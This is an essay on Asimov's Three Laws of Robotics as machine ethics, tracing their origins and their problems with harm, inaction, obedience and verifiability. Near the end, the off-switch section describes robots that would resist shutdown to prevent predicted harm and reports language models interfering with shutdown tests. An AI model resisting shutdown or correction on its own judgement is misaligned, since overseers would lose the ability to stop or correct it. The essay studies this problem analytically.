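# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as Machine Ethics, and the Case for a Rule on Acknowledging Error

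## The Three Laws and what Asimov wrote them to do

The Three Laws of Robotics are a ranked set of rules for the behaviour of robots. The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) first stated them together in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and most of his later robot stories rest on them. Scientists and engineers have argued about them ever since. Some take them as a first draft of a code for real machines, others as a warning against trusting any such code. In substance they run:

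1. A robot must not injure a human being, and must not let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so far as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

The subordinate clauses do much of the work. The First Law holds two duties, and the second of them, the inaction clause, obliges a robot to step in when a person is in danger from something else. The other two laws each end in an exception, and the exceptions do the ranking. Obedience holds "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law", and self-protection gives way to both safety and obedience. Taken literally this is a strict priority, an ordering in which a lower rule counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the engineering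 magazine *IEEE Computer*, spelled out some results. Nobody can use such a robot as an accomplice in murder or suicide, but anybody, it seems, can order it to take itself apart. (Decades later Asimov put a "Zeroth Law", about humanity as a whole, on top of the other three.)

### Where the laws came from

Asimov started writing about robots because the existing stories bored him. The word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced work), was then about twenty years old. Audiences learned it from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which the artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and American magazines ran the same plot over and over. Clarke quotes Asimov complaining about this "dull hundred-times-told tale", a descendant of *Frankenstein*, and objecting to its moral. Asimov accepted that knowledge has its dangers but saw no reason to respond by retreating from knowledge. His own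 robots would be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay, which Inside Science quotes, he wrote that a robot should meet safety requirements like any other machine, and that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

Others had written about harmless robots before Asimov. In 1939 Earl and Otto Binder, brothers who shared the pen name Eando Binder, published "I, Robot", about a kindly machine that people misunderstand. Asimov met them that May and within days began "Robbie", the story of a little girl's robot nursemaid, which came out in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow". That version contains none of the Three Laws. Asimov revised the story for his 1950 collection, also named *I, Robot*, and in the revised text the girl's father cites the First Law and calls harm from a robot "a mathematical impossibility".

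The laws go back to a conversation on 23 December 1940 between Asimov, then 20, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. Asimov had brought him an idea for a story about a telepathic robot, and according to Kirkus Reviews, Campbell answered by describing the rules such a machine would have to follow. The two men never agreed on who had invented them. The blog post *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009) summarises the account in Asimov's autobiography. Asimov remembered Campbell making up the laws on the spot and counting them off on his fingers, while Campbell held that he had only summed up the logic of stories Asimov had already written. A friend, Randall Garrett, later suggested that the laws came out of their partnership, and Asimov liked the idea. If Campbell was right, the laws began as a description of how some likeable fictional robots already behaved, and only later became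 a design.

According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (May 1941), a story about a telepathic robot, ten months before all three laws appeared. Asimov traced the inaction clause to Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which amends the commandment against killing with the advice that one "needst not strive officiously to keep alive", whereas Asimov's robots must strive to do so. Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* points to a set of three laws that predates Asimov's, in a June 1941 story by William P. McGivern. In it, somebody instructs a robot to be industrious, efficient and useful, and calls these the three laws of its behaviour. All three concern work, which comes second in Asimov's list.

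In *A Question of Responsibility*, Waldrop (1987) credited Asimov with the near disappearance of stories about robots that turn mindlessly on their masters. Engineers read Asimov too. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to *I, Robot*, and Clarke thought working roboticists knew the laws well enough to be influenced by them, "if only subconsciously".

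### A safe tool or a good man

Asimov gave his fullest defence of the laws forty years after devising them, in a magazine for owners of home computers. In *The Three Laws*, Asimov (1981) declined to take much credit for them, writing that they were obvious from the start because they apply to every tool people use. A knife, for example, has a handle so that the user can hold it safely. It has a sharp edge so that it cuts well, though the edge must not make the knife unsafe. Its maker chooses a tough material so that it will not snap or go blunt, provided this does not make it less safe or effective. Asimov saw the same order of safety, effectiveness and durability in the United States Constitution, which had to avoid tyranny, respond to the people's needs and last, and even in a person's attitude to diet or exercise.

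The analogy fits the order of the laws better than their content. A knife's handle protects only the person holding it, whereas the First Law protects every human being, including the owner's enemies. Hand tools also have nothing like the inaction clause, which requires a robot to notice when a stranger is in danger and act. Finally, a cutler settles the trade-off between safety and sharpness once, when making the knife, while a robot would have to settle such trade-offs again in each new situation, based on whatever it had perceived.

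People often asked Asimov whether his laws would govern robots that were versatile enough to choose among courses of action. He said they would, and called the laws "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", though he added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational. His answer covers how people should deal with robots but not what a robot would have to work out for itself.

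Asimov defends the laws differently in his story "Evidence". A politician accuses Stephen Byerley, a lawyer who is about to run for mayor, of being a robot in human form. He consults Susan Calvin, the "robopsychologist" of the company that makes all the robots. She explains that breaking one of the laws would prove Byerley isn't a robot, but if he keeps them all, he could be a robot or "may simply be a very good man", because the laws are also "the essential guiding principles of a good many of the world's ethical systems". The Third Law, she says, matches the human instinct for self-preservation. The Second matches how people with a social conscience defer to doctors, bosses and governments, even when this makes them less comfortable or safe. The First matches how good people protect others, even at the risk of their own lives.

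Calvin improves the laws a little as she translates them. Her good citizen defers to "proper authority", while the Second Law would have a robot obey any human being, a burglar as readily as a judge, so long as nobody gets hurt. Her account of what the laws are for is also quite different from the engineering one. On the engineering reading, a robot that injures somebody is defective, and the fault and the remedy lie with its manufacturer. As with any tool, the most anyone could want from the robot itself is a warning signal. On Calvin's reading, the robot has done wrong, and it starts to make sense to expect from it what people expect of one another: that it admit what it did and put right what it can.

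### How the laws work in the stories

In the stories, the manufacturer builds the laws into the robot's "positronic brain", an invented device of platinum-iridium about the size of a human brain, rather than programming them as three English sentences. The familiar wording comes from a handbook that characters recite. Gregory Powell, an engineer in "Runaround", explains how the laws work inside the brain. Each law sets up a "potential", something like a voltage, that pushes the robot towards one action or away from another, and when two laws conflict, the stronger potential wins. If a robot knows it is walking into danger, for example, the Third Law sets up a potential that turns it back. But if a person has ordered it to go there, the Second Law sets up a higher potential, and the robot carries on at the risk of its existence.

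This usually produces the same result as the written ranking, but the strengths can vary. Asimov has the company strengthen the Third Law in an especially expensive model, and a casual order sets up a weaker potential than an urgent one. Under a strict ranking neither fact would matter, because even a casual order would outrank the robot's safety. With competing strengths, a weak order and a strong aversion to danger can cancel out, as they do for the robot in "Runaround". The written laws only summarise what the machinery does in ordinary cases.

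The characters still make large claims for it. The father in "Robbie" insists that a robot would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law, and Calvin says that nobody can construct a positronic brain without the three rules. Asimov was not wholly consistent on this point. In the early stories the laws are careful engineering safeguards, which the company can and sometimes does modify, and in later ones they are part of the mathematics of the brain itself. In either case, a robot's circuits physically prevent it from breaking these laws, whereas a citizen can break the law of the land. But the circuits guarantee obedience only to the law as the brain represents it. They don't ensure that the brain's version of "harm" or "order" matches what people had in mind.

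Most of the plots come from that gap. Clarke recounts one in which a robot, told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly", pulls with a robot's strength, bends the bar and ruins the controls of a vital experiment. The mind-reading robot of "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear instead of unwelcome truths. SF Encyclopedia describes many of the stories as puzzles that Asimov developed from quibbles over definitions and from clashes between modified versions of the laws. Asimov wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed and that, to his great relief, he could always find a new angle in their 61 words.

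The laws had two conflicting purposes. Within the fiction they make robots safe, but Asimov also used them to create stories, and laws that worked perfectly would have given him very few. Clarke concluded that they were primarily a literary device. The sociologist Robert Dingwall went further in *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025), arguing that the engineers and entrepreneurs who admire Asimov for showing that rules can govern conduct take him to be doing nearly the opposite of what he does, since he sets up rule-governed worlds in order to subvert them. On this view, every rule has an unwritten "etcetera clause", because how people apply it depends on context that the rule does not describe.

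That may credit Asimov with more of a thesis than he had, since he was still sincerely recommending the laws in 1981. A writer who needs a plot looks for cases in which a rule fails, so the stories don't show how often the laws would fail, and no one can build a positronic brain to check. The stories are more useful as counterexamples. If a robot in even one coherent story follows a rule to the letter and does something nobody wanted, the rule does not capture what its author meant.

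### Rules for machines and rules for their makers

Machine ethics is the study of how machines themselves should make moral decisions, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use them. Talk about "robot laws" can blur the two. A rule for makers requires a person or company to do something, such as fit a guard or recall a faulty batch, and a court can fine a company that ignores it. A rule for machines has to work inside the machine as it acts, with nobody else there to interpret the rule. The knife essay is about makers, but the laws as written belong to machine ethics because they govern what the robot does.

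To be useful to an engineer, such a rule has to work as a safety specification, a statement of what a system must and must not do that is precise enough to build to and test against. "The arm must stop when anything crosses the light beam around it" qualifies, since a designer knows what to make and an inspector knows how to check it. "A robot may not injure a human being" is much more ambitious and much less definite. As Clarke points out, a robot following the laws must be able to tell people from robots and an order from a casual request, and it must understand harm as more than physical injury. A researcher objects, in a slide titled *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, that laws are "inevitably ambiguous and require judges". Human judges mostly rule after the event, but Asimov's robot has to interpret the laws itself as it acts.

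Do the Three Laws work as a safety specification, and if not, would adding a rule about error fix them? Such a rule is worth considering because none of the three laws mentions truth, knowledge or mistakes. They tell a robot what to bring about and what to prevent, but a robot is, in Clarke's words, "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and will sometimes fail. A robot that confuses two medicines can poison a patient while, as far as it can tell, obeying all three laws. An acknowledgement rule would require a robot to say when it does not know, report its mistakes and correct what it can. This may not add anything, since a robot that must not let people come to harm may already have to admit an error whenever silence would hurt someone.

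## The First Law: harm, humanity and inaction

To build the First Law into a machine, an engineer would have to turn it into a test that the machine applies to each possible action. Asimov never wrote one out, but a minimal version might have the machine list the human beings the action could affect, predict what will happen to each of them, and reject the action if the chance that any of them comes to harm within some period exceeds some limit. The law uses the terms "human being" and "harm" without defining them, and it does not mention the period or the limit, which any machine would need to run the test.

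The inaction clause applies the same test to doing nothing. A robot could otherwise almost always obey the law by standing still, but under the clause standing still can also break the law, and in some situations every option does.

### Who counts as human

On Solaria, a planet in Asimov's later novels, people build robots with the Three Laws but tell them that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. The guardian robots can then attack visitors from other worlds without inner conflict or malfunction. The First Law protects only those who fit the robot's definition of "human", so the people who write that definition decide whom the robot may kill.

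Some of Asimov's robots see this danger and, as Clarke recounts, define "human" broadly enough to include every member of *Homo sapiens*. That closes the loophole in theory, but a robot can't check a stranger's genes at a distance. It has to judge by build, movement or voice, and so can mistake a human for a nonhuman or the reverse. In one of Asimov's books for younger readers, a robot from a world of uniformly tall people nearly kills a short man because its master has convinced it that the man isn't human. In another novel, a robot that looks human confuses an ordinary robot and slows its reactions.

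An engineer can at least choose which mistake the robot is more likely to make. If it treats anything that might be a person as a person, it will sometimes protect a shop dummy, but that does much less harm than failing to protect a person. This caution only helps when the robot is unsure what it is looking at, and sometimes the definition of a human is itself in dispute. Clarke wonders whether artificial limbs, pacemakers and mechanical lungs will gradually blur the line between people and robots. In Asimov's "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", two robots conclude that mind and character matter more than bodily form, and that they are therefore the only true humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of very capable AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that the law is too narrow because it gives no weight to animals that can suffer or to digital minds.

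### What counts as harm

Read literally, the First Law forbids a robot both to cut open a patient's abdomen, which is an injury, and to leave a burst appendix alone, which would let the patient come to harm. Asimov's stories eventually include robot surgeons, because his more advanced robots compare the two harms and choose the smaller. Even Robbie knocks the breath out of the little girl he looks after when he snatches her from the path of a tractor.

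Comparing harms is sensible, but a law to minimise harm is different from a law that forbids it. Minimising harm also requires a scale for measuring it. Bostrom asks how a robot should weigh physical pain against ugly architecture or social injustice, and whether a sadist suffers harm when somebody stops him tormenting his victim. If thwarting a person's wishes counts as harm, a robot that rescues the victim also harms the sadist and has to weigh the two harms. If thwarted wishes never count, the mind-reading robot of "Liar!" had no reason to worry about hurt feelings. Most people would say some disappointments matter and the sadist's does not, but this is a moral judgement about whose wishes deserve respect. Engineers would want the law to give a machine such judgements, but the machine needs them before it can apply the law.

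Counting people is one possible way round this. One of Asimov's robots explains that robots "go by numbers" because judging people's talent or usefulness would take so long that they could hardly act. As Clarke observes, the First Law as written does not even provide for a single terrorist who threatens many lives, and several of the stories rely on an unstated reading that allows a robot to injure one person to save more. But going by numbers has a well-known problem. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, gives the standard philosophical case of a doctor who kills one person and shares out the organs among five patients who need them. Counting lives favours the killing, but people recoil from it because of shared intuitions, which Danaher worries a machine may lack. He thinks every moral rule we know of is open to some counterexample like this.

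Military drones show the same difficulty outside fiction. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell describes a drone whose operator directs it to kill attackers to save fellow citizens. He concludes that the drone is both following the First Law and not following it.

### How likely, and how soon

Almost anything a robot does near people carries some risk to them, so a useful robot has to accept some risk. Bostrom considers the strictest alternative, minimizing the chance that anyone comes to harm, and points out that the other two laws would then never matter, because some action could always reduce the risk slightly further.

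A fixed limit avoids that, but a limit on each action can be much looser than it sounds. If the limit were a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and a household robot ran that risk a thousand times a day, it would hurt somebody about once every three years. A thousand such robots would together hurt somebody about once a day.

The law also leaves open how to compare a large risk to a few people with a small risk to many, another of Bostrom's questions. Suppose a robot has to move a tank of chemicals by one of two routes. On the first, two workers each run a one-in-ten risk of injury. On the second, a million residents each run a one-in-a-million risk. A robot that minimizes expected injuries will choose the first route, where the expected number is 0.2 rather than one. A robot that must never expose anyone to a risk above one in a hundred will choose the second. An inspector who had only the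 text of the First Law could not fault either robot.

The period over which a robot weighs harm matters just as much. A surgical patient is worse off an hour after the first incision but much better off a month later, so a robot that looked only an hour ahead would never operate. It would still fetch cigarettes, whereas a robot that looked fifty years ahead would refuse to fetch them and might refuse to fetch butter too. Looking further ahead also takes time, which a person in danger may not have. A robot that stops to collect more data may find a better plan, or may still be collecting data when it is too late, a problem Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis".

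### The inaction clause

Asimov dropped the second half of the law in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). People at a research station work for short periods among gamma rays, at doses that don't hurt them but destroy a positronic brain. The station keeps losing robots because they rush in to rescue people who might forget to leave in time. So it obtains some robots whose First Law only forbids harming a human being.

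Susan Calvin sees how a robot with no duty to prevent harm could kill a man. The robot holds a heavy weight above him and lets go, which does him no harm because the robot knows it is quick and strong enough to catch the weight. Once the weight is falling, gravity rather than the robot is causing the harm, so the robot may choose not to catch it. The man dies, although neither decision broke the rule against harming him.

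The gap exists partly because the robot tests its decisions one at a time. If it had to predict its own later conduct, and foresaw that it would not catch the weight, it could not let go. A fairly narrow duty to prevent harm from dangers that the robot itself has started would also close the gap. English and American common law has roughly this rule. A passer-by generally has no duty to pull a stranger out of a river, but somebody who knocked the stranger in may well have one, even if it was an accident.

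Asimov's clause goes much further, since it covers every danger to every person, whatever the cause. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor argues that robots built to serve people might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent. He adds that a robot personal assistant might keep blocking its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk.

Jack Williamson had already written that story in "With Folded Hands", also from 1947. His humanoids exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm", and they count stress, unhappiness and unhealthy habits as harm. They forbid anything that might be dangerous, until people have nothing left to do but sit with folded hands. Danaher takes the idea to its limit by imagining a superintelligent robot that puts all of humanity into artificial comas so that nobody can get hurt.

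Danaher doubts that a better definition of harm would prevent the comas. Each new exception fixes one absurd result and leaves others that its writer has not thought of, as people who draft statutes know. But Sorell's other example suggests that definitions are not the only problem.

Sorell imagines an elderly woman who wants to take a steep walk. She knows she may fall, but would rather live with the after-effects than with constant monitoring. A broken hip is harm on any definition, so the First Law requires her robot to stop her. The robot would disobey an order to stand aside, because obedience ranks below preventing harm. Sorell thinks robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's decision when only minor injury is at stake, but the inaction clause doesn't allow this.

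A manufacturer could narrow the duty, for example by requiring a care robot to call for help if its user has been on the floor for two minutes and does not answer. An inspector could test that with a stopwatch. Bostrom uses the term "domesticity" for the general approach of confining a machine to a narrow context and a few kinds of action. This makes for a much better safety specification, but it requires giving up the First Law's goal of protecting everyone from all harm.

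### The Zeroth Law

Asimov extended the First Law from individuals to humanity. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Susan Calvin suggests that the machines running the world's economy protect humanity as a whole. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots make this a rule, the Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The Zeroth Law overrides the First when protecting one person would endanger humanity.

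Asimov added the Zeroth Law because a robot under a strict First Law would have to protect an individual even if the survival of the species were at stake. But a robot that weighs how many people would be harmed can already handle many such cases, since a plague that threatens humanity also threatens a great many people. The Zeroth Law makes a difference when the harm to humanity does not show up as harm to identifiable people, as with stagnation or a lost future, and this is the hardest kind of harm to judge.

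Asimov's characters notice the problem at once. In the passages Clarke quotes, a roboticist asks whether anyone can point to humanity, or see an injury to it. The telepathic robot Giskard answers that he can detect the hum of Earth's combined mental activity, but this does not measure harm. Giskard becomes the first robot to act on the new law, but he is unsure whether he has done humanity any good, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. His companion Daneel survives to apply the law for thousands of years. Asked in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) how he decides what injures humanity, Daneel admits that the law was an answer only in theory: "In practice, we could never decide." He explains that injury to a person can be estimated, but humanity is an abstraction.

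The Zeroth Law is a worse specification than the law it overrides because it lets a robot set aside a fairly clear duty to the person in front of it based on a forecast that nobody can check. Jacques Brécard anticipated this danger in his 1956 French translation of *The Caves of Steel*, in which a detective reflects bitterly that a robot may not harm anyone unless it finds a way to prove that the harm would benefit humanity in general.

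### Can a program check for harm?

Suppose somebody solved all of this and produced a perfect definition of harm. It would be natural to want a checking program that could examine any robot's software and report whether running it would ever hurt anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no such checker can exist. (Alfonseca and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.)

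Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input.

1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
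2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if T finishes, and only then.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer also settles whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the harm checker cannot exist.

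For example, T might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that there is no such number. To clear the new program as safe, the checker would have to prove the conjecture. Running the program would not be enough, because a search that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, assuming that such a machine could run any program. But the program in their proof is crude, and its danger does not depend on intelligence. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result from harm to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which restates the theorem for AI, notes that it covers only what a program does. A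 checker can still determine, for instance, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

The proof rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it does not show that any particular robot is impossible to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think these methods are no use for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

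*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building a system from parts with proven properties, rather than building it first and trying to prove its properties afterwards. A basic neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops, so in principle one could test it on every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2 to the power L possible values, and at 300 bits that already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding a filter takes less computation. A second program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect and replaces anything unacceptable with a safe default. The guarantee can fail if the network runs in a loop, as in a system that keeps acting until its own output signals that it has finished, but a hard limit on the number of steps restores it.

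The filter is hard to reconcile with the First Law, however. It needs a default that is acceptable in every situation, and for most machines that means stopping. Under the inaction clause, stopping can itself be a violation, so the filter may have no safe default. Melo and colleagues also say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For a First Law robot, that means deciding who is human and what counts as harm.

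### Vague laws and human judges

Courts apply statutes that require "reasonable care" or forbid "harm" without listing every case, so perhaps a capable robot could apply vague rules too. Moor argues similarly that people act ethically without an algorithm for every situation, so a robot might use whatever procedure people use, and it would not have to be perfect. He would assess the robot's competence one area at a time, by comparing its decisions with people's or, preferably, by asking it to justify its own.

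The reply does show that vagueness alone does not make the law unworkable. It also weakens the argument from absurd examples, since the robot that puts everyone in a coma interprets the law in a way no sane judge would. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, fairly adds that the examples mostly show that a few people who spent a little time on the problem failed to write a watertight rule, and that nobody knows what a thousand researchers could do in a decade.

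But courts have a lot of help that the First Law lacks. Bostrom himself calls a legal system perhaps the closest thing to a set of rules for a superintelligence, and explains why it works. It developed through long trial and error, legislators can revise it, and judges and juries use common sense to reject readings that nobody intended. Precedent also narrows the vague terms, so after enough decided cases a driver has a fair idea of what reasonable care involves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky stress in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that this predictability matters to the people who live under the rules.

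A manufacturer could copy some of this by assembling thousands of decided cases (the steep walk, the burst appendix, the worker among the gamma rays), training the robot on some of them and testing it on the rest. That may well be the best anyone can do. But the cases would then be the specification, and the First Law would be little more than its title. Two manufacturers could start from the same law, choose different cases and sell robots that behave quite differently in the same situation.

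The comparison is least helpful for the inaction clause. Legal duties to rescue are fairly narrow, even in countries that impose them on passers-by, so judges have no long record of applying a duty as wide as Asimov's. A judge who misreads a statute decides one case badly, and a higher court can overturn the decision, but robots running the same software may all misread the First Law in the same way at once. Courts also correct their mistakes only when somebody appeals. When a robot misjudges a risk in a private flat, nobody may be able to review the mistake unless the robot reports it.

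## The Second and Third Laws and the order of priority

A robot has less to predict under the Second Law than under the First. It needs to recognise an order, understand it and check that nobody will get hurt. But the law covers every order from every human being. Clarke quotes Lester del Rey, another science fiction writer of the 1940s, on the "built-in unquestioning obedience" this produces. The law also has no rule for cases where two people give conflicting orders.

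### Whose orders count

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, imagine robots that obey too readily. A stranger in the street asks a robot to follow him, and it does. A care-home robot leaves the common area, where it is on duty, because one resident wants help in her room. A contractor asks for one more plank for a floor, and his robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Nobody gets hurt, so the First Law doesn't prevent any of this, and each robot goes wrong for a different reason. The stranger has no authority over the robot. The resident has some, but not enough to change where the robot is on duty. The contractor may ask for planks, but he didn't mean for the robot to take one from the neighbour's fence.

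The First Law can block a bad order indirectly. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (2017), the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe an elderly woman who dozes off on a park bench beside her caretaker robot. A prankster tells the robot to buy him a pizza, and it leaves to find one. The First Law might keep the robot there if it looked far enough ahead to see that the woman could come to harm while she sleeps alone. But a robot that knew who was entitled to give it orders would stay without having to predict anything.

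Authority cannot settle every conflict between orders, because people with equal authority can disagree. Suppose two residents of a care home ask a robot for the television remote at the same time, each wanting a different programme. The Second Law requires it to obey both. If it follows the latest order, the residents can send it back and forth indefinitely. If it follows the earliest, nobody can correct a mistaken order. In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), the source of this example, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have the robot turn down the resident who got her choice the day before. This is sensible, but it relies on a principle of fairness that is not in the Three Laws.

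### Grounds for refusing an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an order. They took the idea from the study of language, where "felicity conditions" are the circumstances in which it makes sense to accept a request. The robot has to check:

1. **Knowledge:** does it know how to do this?
2. **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it, now and normally?
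3. **Priority and timing:** can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. **Social role:** does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. **Permissibility:** would doing it violate any norm?

A robot that lacks the knowledge, ability or time to carry out an order cannot obey it, so refusing on those grounds is uncontroversial. The conditions on role and permissibility matter more because they let a robot refuse an order it could carry out.

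Briggs and Scheutz turned these two conditions into logical rules and ran them on a Nao, a humanoid robot about two feet tall. Under the central rule, the robot adopts a goal it is obliged to pursue unless something permits it not to. It is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. The robot may decline anything that could harm an agent, including itself.

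In the demonstration, the Nao stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. It accepts the goal and starts its walking routine, which first checks the sonar. The sonar finds no surface ahead, so the attempt fails and the robot explains why. When the person repeats the order, the robot doesn't try, because it now believes there is no support ahead and its rules imply that walking would be unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot treats this as an exception to its rule about edges, and when the person gives the order again, it walks off the table into the person's arms.

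IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that this switches the Second and Third Laws, since the robot disobeys a person to avoid damaging itself. That is true of the rule, but the person who gave the order can lift the refusal just by promising to catch the robot. The refusal works well as a warning to somebody who hasn't noticed the edge. It doesn't protect against malice, because the robot can't check whether anybody will really catch it, and Briggs and Scheutz admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a fall. Their rules about roles also leave a gap when two supervisors want opposite things, because the robot has an obligation to each and the rules don't rank those obligations.

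Even so, it is useful for a robot to be able to object. Briggs and colleagues consider an order to walk off a cliff. An objection reveals the mistake if the speaker has made one, and if the speaker means to wreck the robot, a refusal protects whoever owns it or depends on it. But every new ground for refusal gives the robot another way to be wrong. For example, a Nao with a faulty sonar might refuse to cross a solid floor.

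### Self-protection and the off switch

The Third Law usually serves the robot's owner, who paid for the machine and wants it to keep working. In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe a day in the life of an imagined care robot called EthEl. She starts the morning at her charger until her batteries are full. Her duty to do good then outweighs her duty to maintain herself, so she goes round asking residents whether they need anything. When one of them is in distress, she fetches a nurse. Later, when the residents are absorbed in a television show and her batteries are running low, she goes back to charge.

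Under Asimov's ranking, the robot would spend its day in much the same way, provided the residents sometimes stopped asking for things. If they never stopped, a robot that always put orders above self-protection would keep bringing drinks until its battery died, and then it could not fetch a nurse for anyone. A robot that planned ahead would recharge so that it could help in the next emergency, as the First Law requires. Most of a robot's reasons to protect itself come from the first two laws, because a broken robot can neither protect people nor obey them. The Third Law adds a reason only when nobody needs the robot for anything.

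The order of priority matters when someone wants to switch the robot off. If a person orders it to shut down, the robot should comply, because the Second Law outranks the Third. But if a technician reaches for the switch without giving an order, only the Third Law applies, and the robot should step out of reach if being switched off counts as a threat to its existence. A designer can fix this fairly easily by making the robot treat reaching for the switch as an order to shut down.

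The inaction clause causes a more serious problem. A robot that expects somebody to come to harm if it shuts down has to ignore an order to do so, and a robot that watches over thousands of people can nearly always expect that. It would resist shutdown to protect people even if its predictions were wrong, which is when people would most want to switch it off. Preventing this requires an exception to the First Law, such as a rule that the robot defers to whoever is entitled to switch it off. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and researchers dispute whether the cause was a drive for self-preservation or only unclear instructions.

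### The bullies in "The Bicentennial Man"

A robot that will shut down for anybody has the opposite problem, which Asimov explored in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew, a household robot with a gift for carving wood, wins the right to be paid for his work with the help of the family's youngest daughter, Little Miss. She also helps him win his freedom in court, but the Three Laws still govern him. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. He has to obey because orders outrank his own survival, and he can't fight the bullies off without risking injury to them. Little Miss's son arrives in time to stop them.

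In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), Susan Leigh Anderson uses this scene to argue that the laws are a poor basis for machine ethics whether or not robots matter morally.

Anderson first supposes that a robot like Andrew has moral standing, so that his interests count when people decide what is right. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, the ability to want the thing one claims a right to, and the ability to act morally. Andrew seems to pass most of them. He reports that carving makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, and he quivers when he realises that he can't protect himself. If he has moral standing, the laws make him a slave and are immoral. She accepts that it would be very hard to show that a real robot passes any of these tests, since a sceptic can always reply that somebody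 programmed it to act that way.

So she also argues from the opposite assumption, with help from Immanuel Kant. Kant believed that animals have no moral standing but that people should still treat them decently, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". A master should look after a faithful dog that has grown too old to work, since doing so supports his sense of duty towards people. Applied to robots, the argument runs:

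1. How people treat things that resemble them affects how they treat one another.
2. So people should not mistreat a robot that resembles them, even if the robot has no moral standing.
3. The Three Laws allow people to mistreat such a robot, because it has to go along with whatever they order.
4. So the laws are unsatisfactory even for robots without moral standing.

Anderson notes that the bullies in the story quickly turn on a human being, calling Andrew's rescuer "pudgy". She also thinks that Kant's argument gets stronger the more a robot resembles a person, so it would apply much more strongly to Andrew than to a welding arm.

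The strongest reply is that the Three Laws are rules for robots and don't permit people to do anything. A robot's duty to obey doesn't give bullies the right to command it, just as training a dog to follow anyone who whistles doesn't give thieves the right to take it. A society could build the Three Laws into its robots and also make it a crime to abuse them. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov’s “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson agrees that the laws strictly imply no permissions or obligations for humans. But she argues that if no other moral principle covers how people treat robots, it is natural to read the laws as licensing a permissive attitude.

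This answer is weak because the missing principle would be easy to supply. But a law against abusing robots would only punish the bullies afterwards, and Andrew needs to be able to refuse their orders. Briggs and Scheutz propose requiring robots to check a speaker's authority, which would let him refuse the bullies, though not necessarily an owner who wanted to see him take himself apart.

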